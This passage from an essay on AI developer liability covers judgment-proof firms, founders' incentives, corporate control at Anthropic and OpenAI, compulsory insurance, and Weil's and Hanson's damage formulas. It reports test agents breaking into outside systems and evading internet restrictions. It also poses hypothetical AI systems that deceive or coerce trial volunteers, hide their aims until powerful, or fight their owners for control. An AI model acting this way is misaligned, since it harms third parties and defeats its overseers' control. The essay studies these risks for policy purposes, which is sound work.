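A direct test would be hard to design. Akey and Appel could compare factories with the same owner under different appeal courts, but a developer usually releases one model for the whole country. Catastrophes are also too rare for researchers to judge a liability rule by counting them. If five developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be one every twenty years on average. If a new rule halved the risk, there would be one every forty years, and it would take centuries of records to be confident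 that the rule had worked. Researchers would have to measure care itself, as Akey and Appel did with factory equipment, and they would need comparable figures from each developer on its safety spending, testing and delayed releases.

The *Bestfoods* evidence is the most relevant to frontier AI. The increase in pollution was largest among subsidiaries of listed companies, which had shareholders, professional managers and legal departments. The results for drillers and bankers could be explained by firms having little to lose, since most of them ran small businesses, but that explanation fits these subsidiaries less well. Pollution also rose even though a separate federal law already regulated how working factories handled their waste. The factories cut back on costly process improvements, which resemble safety research more closely than a driver's or a tree surgeon's caution does.

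Akey and Appel also found that the increase came mainly from companies whose executives stood to gain most from a volatile share price. This could matter for AI developers, whose staff often hold shares and options. But the companies compared differed in other ways too, and Akey and Appel advise caution about the result.

These cases match a developer's position more closely when the harm is larger. Akey and Appel found no reliable increase in pollution among subsidiaries in good financial health. A developer with more than $200bn is in a similar position for most accidents, because it would have to pay for them itself. For a loss of $1,000bn or more, it is closer to the subsidiary that could not pay its clean-up bill. The studies therefore give some reason to worry that developers will be careless about the largest harms, but not about everyday ones.

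Even there, the size of the effect does not carry over. *Bestfoods* changed one rule about one kind of debt, and only for parent companies of subsidiaries that could not pay. A developer facing a possible loss many times its own value is shielded from far more of the harm, which could make the effect larger. But factory owners knew that toxic sites led to clean-up bills, and bankers had seen other banks fail. AI developers have never seen a catastrophe of this kind, so optimism could weaken their response to a change in who pays. Wealth does not guarantee care about known risks either. Akey and Appel cite work on the chemical company DuPont by Shapira and Zingales, who argue that companies can know well that they are liable for pollution and still do harm that society would want them to avoid.

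The Texas result depends on conditions that do not yet exist in AI. Bond companies could look at a driller's record and at many similar wells, and the state could see whether a well had been plugged. An insurer of frontier models would have no comparable record. Requiring insurance might still discourage a developer that no insurer would accept, but premiums would reflect how careful each developer was much less accurately. The Texas rule also moved production from small companies to large ones. Most frontier development already happens at rich companies, so there is less to gain from that shift.

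The avoidance that Ringleb and Wiggins describe would also look different in AI. A contractor with $2m cannot afford to train a frontier model, but it can build a risky product on someone else's model, or run AI agents in a business where an accident would bankrupt it. Victims might then find that the company most clearly at fault cannot pay, and would have to prove that the developer was liable too. If the damage came within days, as with a cyberattack, small companies would have less chance to disappear before the claims arrived than they had with diseases that took decades to develop.

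In one respect, shareholder liability might work better in AI than it did in banking. Depositors chose their banks, and some seem to have watched them less closely when shareholders promised to cover more of the losses. People whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack were not supervising the AI developer, so making its owners liable would not reduce their vigilance. Lenders and business customers could still become less careful if they expected shareholders to cover their losses, but a rule limited to torts would mostly leave their incentives unchanged.

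## What founders and investors would lose besides the company

A developer's founders and investors have more to lose than the money in its accounts. A catastrophe could wipe out the future profits they expect, drive away customers and ruin reputations. In the worst case it would kill the founders along with everyone else. If these losses are large enough, developers may already have good reason to be careful, and capped liability would matter much less.

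### Future profits and reputation

An accident that ruined Anthropic would cost its shareholders about $1,300bn, mostly in future profits, so removing a 1% chance of ruin is worth about $13bn to them. If they could lose only the company's cash and investments, removing that risk would be worth about $2.4bn.

Reputation can also make a company careful about failures that would not ruin it. Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Its prospectus also lists the reputation of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as a risk to the business, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the document counts harm to other people only where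 it might hurt Anthropic. A prospectus is meant to cover risks to the company, but reputation is limited in the same way, because harm to strangers damages a company's reputation only if customers, staff or governments react to it.

Customers don't always react strongly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By October, OpenAI was telling investors that its growth had sped up since the launch of GPT-6 Astra and that its revenue was running at $50bn a year, according to The Paypers. The attack killed nobody, and sales might have grown even faster without it, but it clearly did not drive most customers away.

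Future profits can also give a company a reason to hurry. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic also warned that its safety measures could slow it down relative to less cautious competitors. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that waiting six months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%. The lower risk would be worth $52bn to the shareholders of a company worth $1,300bn. But if rivals could use the delay to take more than about 4% of its future profits, the shareholders would do better if the company released the model at once.

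A company that has already fallen behind has even less reason to wait, because it has few future profits to protect.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI gave up time and money for safety in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

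Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company then stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These decisions probably cost a lot. In October, OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from $50bn a year to $70bn by the end of December. If a two-week pause delayed growth at that pace by two weeks, the company would earn roughly $3bn to $4bn less over the following year. That is still only about 0.3% of the $1,250bn valuation OpenAI was seeking from investors.

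The pauses show that developers will give up revenue after something has visibly gone wrong, but not why they do it. OpenAI and Anthropic may have acted out of concern for other people, or because another break-in could have led to lawsuits, stricter laws or worried staff leaving. The accidents were also small enough for both companies to pay for, so the pauses don't contradict Shavell's model. A long delay to prevent an unprecedented kind of disaster would be stronger evidence. The shelved release comes closest, because OpenAI acted on test results before the model reached the public.

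Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models improve, had committed the company to stop development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed the prospectus on his blog thezvi, concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

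The change fits the earlier example of a race, in which a rival gave the owners a reason to hurry. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic became careless, since the company paused some of its training months later. The change can also be defended on safety grounds, because a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the new policy protects least when the race is close, which is when competition gives developers the strongest reason to skimp on safety.

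### Would founders risk their own lives?

The payoffs would still be asymmetric if AI killed everyone. Founders would lose their fortunes and die along with their customers and the strangers they had endangered, but each founder would bear only a tiny part of the total loss.

Suppose a release carries a 1% risk of human extinction, and value each life at only $1m, far below the official American figure of $13.7m. For eight billion people, the expected loss is

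0.01 × 8 billion × $1m = $80tn

Each founder's share of that loss is one life's worth, or $10,000. According to The Paypers, Anthropic's seven founders together held about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150bn at the offer price of $83 a share. That is about $21bn each, so a release that raised the share price by 1% would make each founder about $210m richer.

A billionaire would pay far more than $10,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying. If a founder would pay 1% of his fortune, he would accept the risk only if the release raised the company's value by more than 1%, or about $13bn. Society's expected loss is about 6,000 times that amount. Even if the company captured only 2.2% of the benefits, Nordhaus's average, a $13bn gain for it would mean about $590bn for everyone, which is still far less than the expected loss. If the founder cared about twenty relatives and friends as much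 as himself, he would want the company to gain about $270bn. His fear of death gives him a reason for caution, but a much weaker one than the danger to everyone else would justify.

The risk to his own life gives a founder almost no reason to prevent catastrophes that would kill only a small fraction of humanity. If a disaster killed 100,000 people at random from the world's population, a founder would have a 1 in 80,000 chance of being among them, yet the harm could exceed the value of his company.

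A founder's beliefs matter too. A founder who puts the risk at one in a million will hardly worry about it. One who expects a rival to build the same system anyway may think that stopping would not make him safer, or even that his own company would handle the system better. People inside one company can disagree about the danger. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of extinction from AI above 10%.

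A strong objection to comparing a founder's life with his shares is that he cannot enjoy any gains if he dies, and if he already has $21bn, another $21bn would buy him little that he could not already buy. A purely selfish founder might therefore refuse even a small risk of death. How small a risk he would refuse depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to him as he gets richer, which is also the central question in an economic model of extinction risk.

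### How much risk people would accept for growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when faster economic growth would be worth a risk of extinction. In his first model, AI makes average consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it. Let u(c) be a person's well-being when she consumes c a year, with death counting as zero, and let u'(c) be the extra well-being from one more dollar. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then

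v(c) = u(c) / (u'(c) × c)

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption of $40,000, so v is about 6. Using AI for another year makes sense as long as v is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10, so people start using it. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and they stop when v reaches 10. If the yearly risk were 2%, the limit would be 5, and they would never start.

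The time it takes v to rise from 6 to 10 depends on γ (gamma), Jones's measure of how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling, however much people consume. They then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer, and accept a 4% chance of extinction.

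In Jones's second model, society either rejects AI and grows by 2% a year, or accepts a one-time risk of extinction in return for much faster growth. He also considers a case in which AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the largest risk that society would accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
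|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people are then accepting one risk of death to reduce another.

In the first model, the number of people cancels out of the equations because everyone shares both the growth and the danger. A developer differs from Jones's society mainly in that it spreads the danger more widely than the growth. A release might double a founder's fortune while giving most people very little, yet expose everyone to the same risk.

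Jones's formulas can also be applied to a single founder. Suppose he consumes 1,000 times the American average, or $40m a year. If γ is 2, he is already so close to the ceiling that he would refuse a risk of death above about 1 in 7,000, even for unlimited wealth. If γ is 1, he would accept a risk of about 5% to double his consumption. Jones expects rich people to be less willing to gamble than poor people, who have more to gain from a higher income.

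But a longer life may tempt a founder more than money. If γ is 2 and AI could halve his yearly chance of dying, the same man would accept a risk of about 25% even if he gained no money. Many founders also plan to give their money away. Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Charities may be able to use a second $20bn almost as well as the first, so a generous founder may not become more cautious as he gets richer. However, he would presumably count other people's deaths as well as his own.

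Jones made up the yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off, so his results are not estimates of how much danger society should accept. He leaves out safety spending and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Someone who thinks human extinction is much worse than the sum of the individual deaths would accept less risk than the table shows.

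### Investors who own a little of everything

The risk of extinction hardly affects how investors value a developer's shares against other investments, because all of them would become worthless. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would do equally badly if AI killed everyone. A lesser disaster would damage some investments and leave others intact, which gives diversified investors a reason to care about harm outside the developer.

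Suppose a pension fund has 100 units of money, with 3 invested in a developer and 97 in other companies. The developer is considering a release that has a 99% chance of adding 10% to its value. The other 1% of the time, the release causes a disaster that wipes out the developer and halves the value of everything else. For the fund, the expected result is

0.99 × 0.3 - 0.01 × (3 + 48.5) = -0.22

For an investor who owns only the 3 units in the developer, it is

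0.99 × 0.3 - 0.01 × 3 = +0.27

The fund should oppose the release, and the other investor should support it. The fund would also support it if more than about 5.3% of its money were in the developer, or if the disaster took less than about 28% off its other holdings. The second condition matters because diversification would give the fund little reason to worry about a catastrophe that did $1,000bn of total harm, which is less than 1% of the value of the world's listed companies.

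*Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) makes the same argument about banks. In its example, a bank's shares are worth $1m. A manager owns half of them, and diversified shareholders own the other half as well as $100m of shares in other companies. The manager can adopt a strategy with a 90% chance of earning the bank $333,000 and a 10% chance of destroying it, which would cut share prices across the market by 10%. On average, the manager would gain $100,000, while the diversified shareholders would gain $100,000 on the bank and lose $1m on their other shares.

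Shareholders who expect the bank's strategy to lose them $1m elsewhere can't avoid that loss by selling their bank shares, and they would miss the $100,000 gain if they sold. The bank's share price therefore rises when it adopts the strategy, even though most of the money invested in the bank belongs to people the strategy will probably make poorer. Stock options make this conflict worse because they reward managers for a higher share price.

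Armour and Gordon are more cautious about applying this to other industries. If an oil well or a nuclear plant causes direct physical harm, tort law makes the company pay for part of it. Governments tend to rescue failing banks, but they may threaten a company like BP with the loss of its licences. Outside banking, Armour and Gordon mention defective software as a possible cause of purely financial losses, which tort law rarely covers. An AI-assisted attack on payment systems could also cause such losses, and the developer would then resemble a bank more than an oil company.

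Large investors have sometimes asked companies to put the rest of the economy ahead of their own profits. *Externalities and the Common Owner* (Condon, 2021) studies investors who pressed oil companies to cut their emissions. Condon imagines the fund manager BlackRock forcing Exxon and Chevron to cut emissions by 40%, at the cost of a fifth of their share price. BlackRock would lose $6.3bn on its holdings in the two companies but avoid an estimated $9.7bn of damage to the rest of its portfolio, based on a standard climate model. Condon calls this calculation an oversimplification, and its result depends on uncertain estimates of climate damage up to the end of the century.

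Shared ownership could also weaken the race between developers. A fund with equal stakes in two rivals would lose nothing when customers moved from one to the other, so it would prefer both to wait.

There are legal and political objections. Directors owe duties to their own company, not to the other companies its shareholders own. A fund manager's clients have different interests, and one with most of her savings in the developer might want it to go ahead. Condon also worries that a few large investors could regulate whole industries without being accountable to the public.

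Diversified investors' interests also only partly match the public's. They would lose money if a disaster damaged company profits, but they wouldn't bear the full value of the lives lost or the losses of people who own no shares. For this reason, Steven Schwarcz argues in *Misalignment* (2015) that even if managers shared investors' interests, they would still leave much of the harm from a large financial failure out of their decisions.

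### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Even investors who wanted a developer to be more careful might be unable to require it. At Anthropic, holders of ordinary shares have 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders, has the other 50.1% through a single special share. A majority of the seven decides how to vote that share, so any four of them can settle a vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Google and Amazon hold a class of share that normally carries no votes.

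The founders therefore have most of the votes with about a tenth of the shares. Financial Express reports that each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, which comes to about $280m at $83 a share. That is enough to keep a founder rich if Anthropic fails, but it is only 1.4% of what each owned. Most of their wealth is still in one company, so they are closer to the bank manager in Armour and Gordon's example than to the diversified shareholders.

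Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can restrain the founders and investors. Its five trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board also has a committee on safety and risk, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety, and he notes that the founders and employees can together overrule it.

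The founders' control has no fixed end date. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the special share.

Anthropic warned investors that this structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. The founders' votes protect a founder from being removed by impatient shareholders for delaying a release, but also protect one who wants to hurry, even if most shareholders are pension funds that would lose from a disaster. Anthropic's caution therefore depends less on what investors stand to lose and more on the judgement of the founders and trustees.

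### Funds that need a few huge successes

Venture funds expect most of their investments to return little or nothing and a few to pay for all the others. Suppose a $1bn fund puts $50m into each of 20 start-ups, and 19 of them return a total of $500m. The fund loses half its money if the last one returns nothing, and triples its money if that stake grows to $2.5bn.

This makes a fund reluctant to accept a modest success. Suppose one of its companies can either sell itself, giving the fund $150m, or take a gamble with a 10% chance of making the fund's stake worth $2.5bn and a 90% chance of making it worthless. The gamble is worth $250m on average, so the fund prefers it, while a founder with everything she owns in the company might prefer to sell. Usually a failed gamble hurts only people who chose to take part. Even if it could also injure strangers, the fund would lose no more than its stake.

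How fund managers are paid adds to this appetite for risk. They commonly keep about a fifth of a fund's profits but don't repay a fifth of its losses. Suppose a fund's stake is worth the $200m it paid, so the managers have no profit to share. A gamble with a 45% chance of doubling the stake and a 55% chance of destroying it is a bad bet for the fund's investors. But on this stake alone, the managers have a 45% chance of earning $40m and nothing to lose.

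The incentive changes once a company succeeds. If the $200m stake is already worth $2bn, the managers' share of the profit is $360m. The same gamble would give them a 45% chance of $760m, or $342m on average, so they would turn it down. Early investors in the leading developers may therefore be more cautious about risking the company than they were at the start. Investors in a developer that is struggling to catch up still have little to lose.

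### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI once limited what its investors could gain. It began as a nonprofit and created a company in 2019 to raise money. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, according to *OpenAI LP* (2019). OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors.

A cap on gains can make a gamble less attractive. Suppose an investor put in $1bn and can receive at most $100bn. A safe plan would make the stake worth $80bn, while a riskier one would make it worth either $200bn or nothing, with equal chances. Without the cap, the risky plan is worth $100bn on average, so the investor prefers it. The cap reduces that average to $50bn, so the investor prefers the safe plan.

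The cap affects the choice only when the investor's returns are fairly close to it. If the stake would be worth $8bn under the safe plan and either $20bn or nothing under the risky one, the investor would gamble with or without the cap. A multiple of 100 is so high that most investors could ignore it for years. The cap also didn't make them pay for harm. It was mainly meant to decide who would receive an enormous fortune if OpenAI succeeded.

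OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. In May of that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the cap made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world with many successful developers. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their value. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%.

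Microsoft's stake was then worth about $135bn, roughly ten times the $13bn it had agreed to invest, so a cap of 100 times would not have affected it. The change matters more if OpenAI becomes many times more valuable. Under the old rules, the nonprofit would eventually have received all further gains. It now splits them with the other owners, although it will receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

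## Ways to make developers and executives bear more of the loss

OpenAI's old cap limited gains, while other proposals would increase how much developers, their rivals or their executives could lose. These proposals differ in whether they charge a company before or after an accident, and they vary widely in how large a harm they can deal with.

### Minimum capital

The simplest rule would bar a company from training or releasing a powerful model unless it had enough money to pay for the damage from a serious accident. Its owners would have to put that money into the company beforehand and leave it there while the danger lasted.

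In his 2005 article, Shavell finds that minimum asset requirements work mainly by keeping out people with very little money, who would take the least care and have the weakest reason to avoid the risky activity. In his model, the requirements do not make those who qualify any more careful, because each person's assets are fixed.

Companies that raise more money have more to lose. In the earlier model, a company with $100bn spent nothing to prevent a $1,000bn catastrophe. If its owners had to put in another $400bn, it would spend $3.5bn on prevention, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 2% to 1%. But $400bn is almost five times what Anthropic and its founders raised in the largest share sale in history. A smaller requirement might achieve nothing, since the company in the model spends nothing on prevention until it has $250bn.

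The rule would also have to define what counts as capital. Cash or government bonds held in trust would protect victims better than a developer's shares, models and customer contracts, which could lose most of their value in the same catastrophe.

The main objection is that a high requirement would exclude small companies whose work is worth the risk. Shavell agrees that this is a real drawback, and he proves that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. A company that could pay for almost all the harm already behaves almost as well as society would want, so excluding it does very little good.

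His result depends on care making accidents less likely. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) studies care that makes accidents less severe, and finds that it can be best to ban judgment-proof people from the activity. AI developers take both kinds of precaution. Testing a model may prevent an attack, while a system for shutting the model down quickly limits the damage.

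### Compulsory insurance

A company that cannot raise the money itself can buy insurance. Suppose a start-up with $1bn sells AI agents that help run power grids, and there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $20bn of harm. Without insurance, the start-up expects to lose $10m a year. If the law required $19bn of cover, a fair premium would be $190m a year, and the company would have to pay in advance for a loss that would otherwise fall mostly on strangers.

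The premium can also make the start-up more careful. If the insurer can check the start-up's precautions and sets the premium accordingly, a safety programme that halves the risk saves the start-up almost $100m a year, compared with $5m without insurance. The start-up would therefore pay $60m for the programme only if it were insured.

This effect stops at the policy limit. Trout estimates that even companies with several large policies have no more than about $20bn of cover. If a developer had $100bn of its own and $20bn of insurance, the first dollar it spent on preventing the $1,000bn catastrophe would save it only 48 cents in expected losses, compared with 40 cents if it were uninsured, so it would still spend nothing. An insurer that has promised $20bn loses $20bn whether an accident does $20bn of harm or $5tn, so the premium does not reflect the difference.

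For this reason, Trout expects insurers to reduce the judgment-proof problem much more at small developers than at the richest ones. He still favours compulsory insurance, partly because insurers can correct founders' overconfidence. His preferred version would cover only catastrophic risks and would encourage the leading developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. It would bar a developer from insuring only through a company it alone owned, since that would bring in no outside money or judgement. He has suggested that the government sell cover, at prices based on risk, for losses too large for private insurers.

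Others have proposed narrower or larger requirements. LawAI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. A blog post called *foom liability* would require the most ambitious developers to have between $10bn and $100bn of cover. The upper figure is five times what Trout estimates companies can buy, so a requirement that high would act as a ban until insurers could offer more.

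In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says he would let a regulator decide how much insurance each model needs. The developer could release the model if an insurer would sell it that much cover at a price it could afford. He thinks this would help with developers who don't believe in the danger, because they would have to convince a more cautious insurer with its own money at stake.

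Compulsory insurance can exclude useful companies too. A start-up with only $150m could not pay a $190m premium, even if its agents produced $500m of benefits for society. Shavell replies that a company can borrow against the profits it expects. That works if customers will pay for the benefits, but not if most of the benefits go to people who pay nothing. In that case, a government could subsidise the premium, which would preserve the company's incentive to be careful.

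A more serious problem arises if insurers cannot tell which developers are careful. The start-up then pays the same $190m premium however careful it is, and has only $810m of its own left to lose. It therefore takes less care than it would without insurance, although the premium may still discourage it from entering a dangerous business. Shavell shows that a minimum capital requirement can work better than compulsory insurance in that case. Cyber insurers had trouble telling which customers were careful, so a law that makes AI developers buy insurance would need to give insurers the right to inspect them.

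Shavell also finds that both rules tend to do harm when a company's accidents injure only its own customers, who can refuse to buy a dangerous product. An insurance requirement for AI should therefore focus on harm to people who aren't the developer's customers.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Insurance cannot cover a harm too large for anyone to pay for. Weil proposes making developers pay earlier, after a smaller accident that could have been much worse. His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them become ill. The developer did not know the system would behave this way, so it could not be sure the system wouldn't do something far more dangerous.

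Suppose the release of this system carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $5tn. The expected loss is

$5tn / 10,000 = $500m

Suppose there was also a 1-in-50 chance of the smaller accident. The developer can pay for the catastrophic risk only in the one case in 50 when that accident happens, so the punitive damages have to be

50 × $500m = $25bn

Before the release, the developer expects to pay $500m in punitive damages on average, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe. It has to take that risk into account even though nobody could collect $5tn from it.

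Weil gives a formula for dividing the money among the victims in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. Each victim receives

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could collect damages for, which is $500m here. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total loss the developer should have expected from smaller accidents. If the clinical trial does $100m of harm, CT is one fiftieth of that, or $2m. A patient with $500,000 of injuries has suffered a quarter of CT and so receives a quarter of N, or $125m. If 200 patients each have injuries of that size, they receive $25bn in total.

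Weil's explanation of CT is inconsistent. He defines it as the harm expected beforehand, but later describes estimating it by working out how much harm the system has actually done. Under the second definition, CT is $100m and the patients receive $500m in total. Before the release, the developer would then expect to pay only $10m, a fiftieth of what it should. The proposal gives the right incentive only under the first definition.

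The last part of the formula measures how closely an injury is related to the catastrophe. EP is 1 if precautions that halve the chance of this injury also halve the chance of the catastrophe. If they cut the chance of the catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP for all the smaller accidents. The example assumes that EP and EA are equal. If the system had also hurt some patients through simple dosing errors, and EP were 0.2 for those errors and 1 for deception, a deceived patient would receive five times as much as a patient with the same injury from a dosing error.

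Such awards could make a developer spend much more on safety. Suppose $200m of extra testing would halve the chance of the $5tn catastrophe. A company with $100bn that faced only ordinary damages would save $5m in expected losses, so it would skip the tests. Under Weil's rule, the tests would save it $250m in expected punitive damages.

But the company still has to be able to pay the award. The release in the earlier example had a 5% chance of causing a $2tn catastrophe, an expected harm of $100bn. If the chance of a smaller, related accident were 1 in 50, the award for that accident would have to be $5tn. Weil's method therefore works best when the catastrophe is very unlikely and related accidents are much more common. It could even cover a risk of extinction. At $1m a life, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of $8bn. If one release in ten led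 to a related accident, the award would be $80bn, which several developers could pay, and if one in fifty did, it would be $400bn.

### What could go wrong with Weil's proposal

Nobody knows the true probabilities. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the jury would award $25bn on the first estimate and $250m on the second. Weil replies that juries don't have to be precise as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. They would consider what a reasonable developer should have known about the particular system at its release, not the danger of AI in general. He also argues that regulators would need to know more than juries, because they would have to know both how large a risk is and what to do about it.

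The reply about regulation is only partly convincing. An official can require a sensible precaution, such as testing whether a model helps people make viruses, without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Juries may also tend to err in the same direction, because they would be judging the system just after it had hurt people and might overestimate how dangerous it had looked beforehand.

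Some catastrophes may come without any earlier accident. A system that hid its aims until it was powerful enough to succeed would give nobody a reason to sue before then. Weil admits in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method could not deal with such a risk. The method can work without an actual accident, but only if the developer expects that one is likely. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 suggest that some dangerous behaviour appears first in cases that do limited damage, but they are weak evidence about whether the worst kinds will.

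Developers might also prevent the smaller accidents and leave the large risk alone. Suppose the company trains its system not to deceive patients, and this reduces the chance of the smaller accident from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 without making a catastrophe any less likely. The award after an accident then rises to $250bn, which in theory keeps the company's expected payment at $500m. But a company with $100bn cannot pay $250bn, so the judgment-proof problem returns and its expected payment falls to $200m. If the chance of the smaller accident were 1 in 5,000, the expected payment would be $20m.

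American constitutional law is probably the largest obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down punitive damages of $145m in a case with $1m of ordinary damages, and said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be acceptable. Weil's formula would give each patient punitive damages of 250 times the ordinary damages. The Court had upheld a much higher ratio in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did, but that harm threatened the company that sued. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, which would include most of the people a catastrophe would kill.

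If courts limited the punitive damages to nine times the patients' losses, the total would be $900m and the developer would expect to pay $18m instead of $500m. Most states also allow punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar. Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to drop this requirement on their own. State legislatures could drop it, and he thinks a statute that warned developers in advance might meet some of the Supreme Court's concerns.

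A legislature could instead make the developer pay the $25bn to the government as a civil penalty. That would avoid giving a patient $125m for a $500,000 injury, which might tempt people to exaggerate their injuries or even seek them out. But the penalty would have to satisfy the separate constitutional ban on excessive fines.

A country that adopted the proposal alone might also drive developers abroad. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. He adds that damages have little influence on governments, which are often immune from lawsuits and respond more to voters than to costs. Despite these limits, he argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should have the main role because it directly addresses the risks developers impose on other people.

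### Hanson's formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler version in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people are, and he wanted a rule that would help a great deal if the danger was real and cost little if it was not. Developers would have to pay for near misses, which should be rare if the danger is imaginary.

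Under his rule, a developer pays

D = (M + H) × F^n

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount that the law adds, and F is a multiplier greater than 1. The number n counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
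- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control
- it stole other people's property

Developers would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance.

Hanson does not choose values for M and F, so this example assumes $100m for M and 2 for F. The clinical trial did $100m of harm and arguably showed four of the signs: the system was an agent, it had a wide range of tasks, it deceived people, and its owner failed to notice. The developer would pay ($100m + $100m) × 2⁴, or $3.2bn. If it had monitored the system properly, only three signs would apply and it would pay $1.6bn. An accident that did the same harm but showed all eight signs would cost it $51.2bn.

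Unlike Weil's formula, this method spares the jury from estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A developer also knows in advance which features of an accident would double its bill. But the result depends as much on the choice of F as Weil's does on the disputed probability. If F were 3, the clinical trial would cost $16.2bn.

Weil finds the formula arbitrary. It gives equal weight to all eight signs, and several are matters of degree. A jury would still have to decide whether a system that rewrites some of its own code is "self-improving". Hanson's rule also does less than Weil's to discourage developers from preventing only small accidents. If the clinical trial incident became ten times less likely, Weil's award would rise, but Hanson's would stay at $3.2bn, so the expected payment under Hanson's rule would fall by nine tenths.

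A legislature could combine the two approaches by using Weil's method to choose Hanson's numbers. Weil likes the idea of a formula whose parts a jury could easily estimate, but he doesn't think anyone knows enough yet to write a good one.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman uses the term "shared residual liability" for making rivals pay what the responsible developer cannot. He bases the idea on the funds through which American insurers cover customers of a failed insurer.

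Suppose a developer with $100bn causes a $1,000bn catastrophe, and its four rivals have $125bn each. If the rivals had to contribute, the victims would receive up to $600bn instead of $100bn. This is the largest increase in compensation that any of the proposals here could provide soon after a disaster, though it would still leave at least $400bn unpaid.

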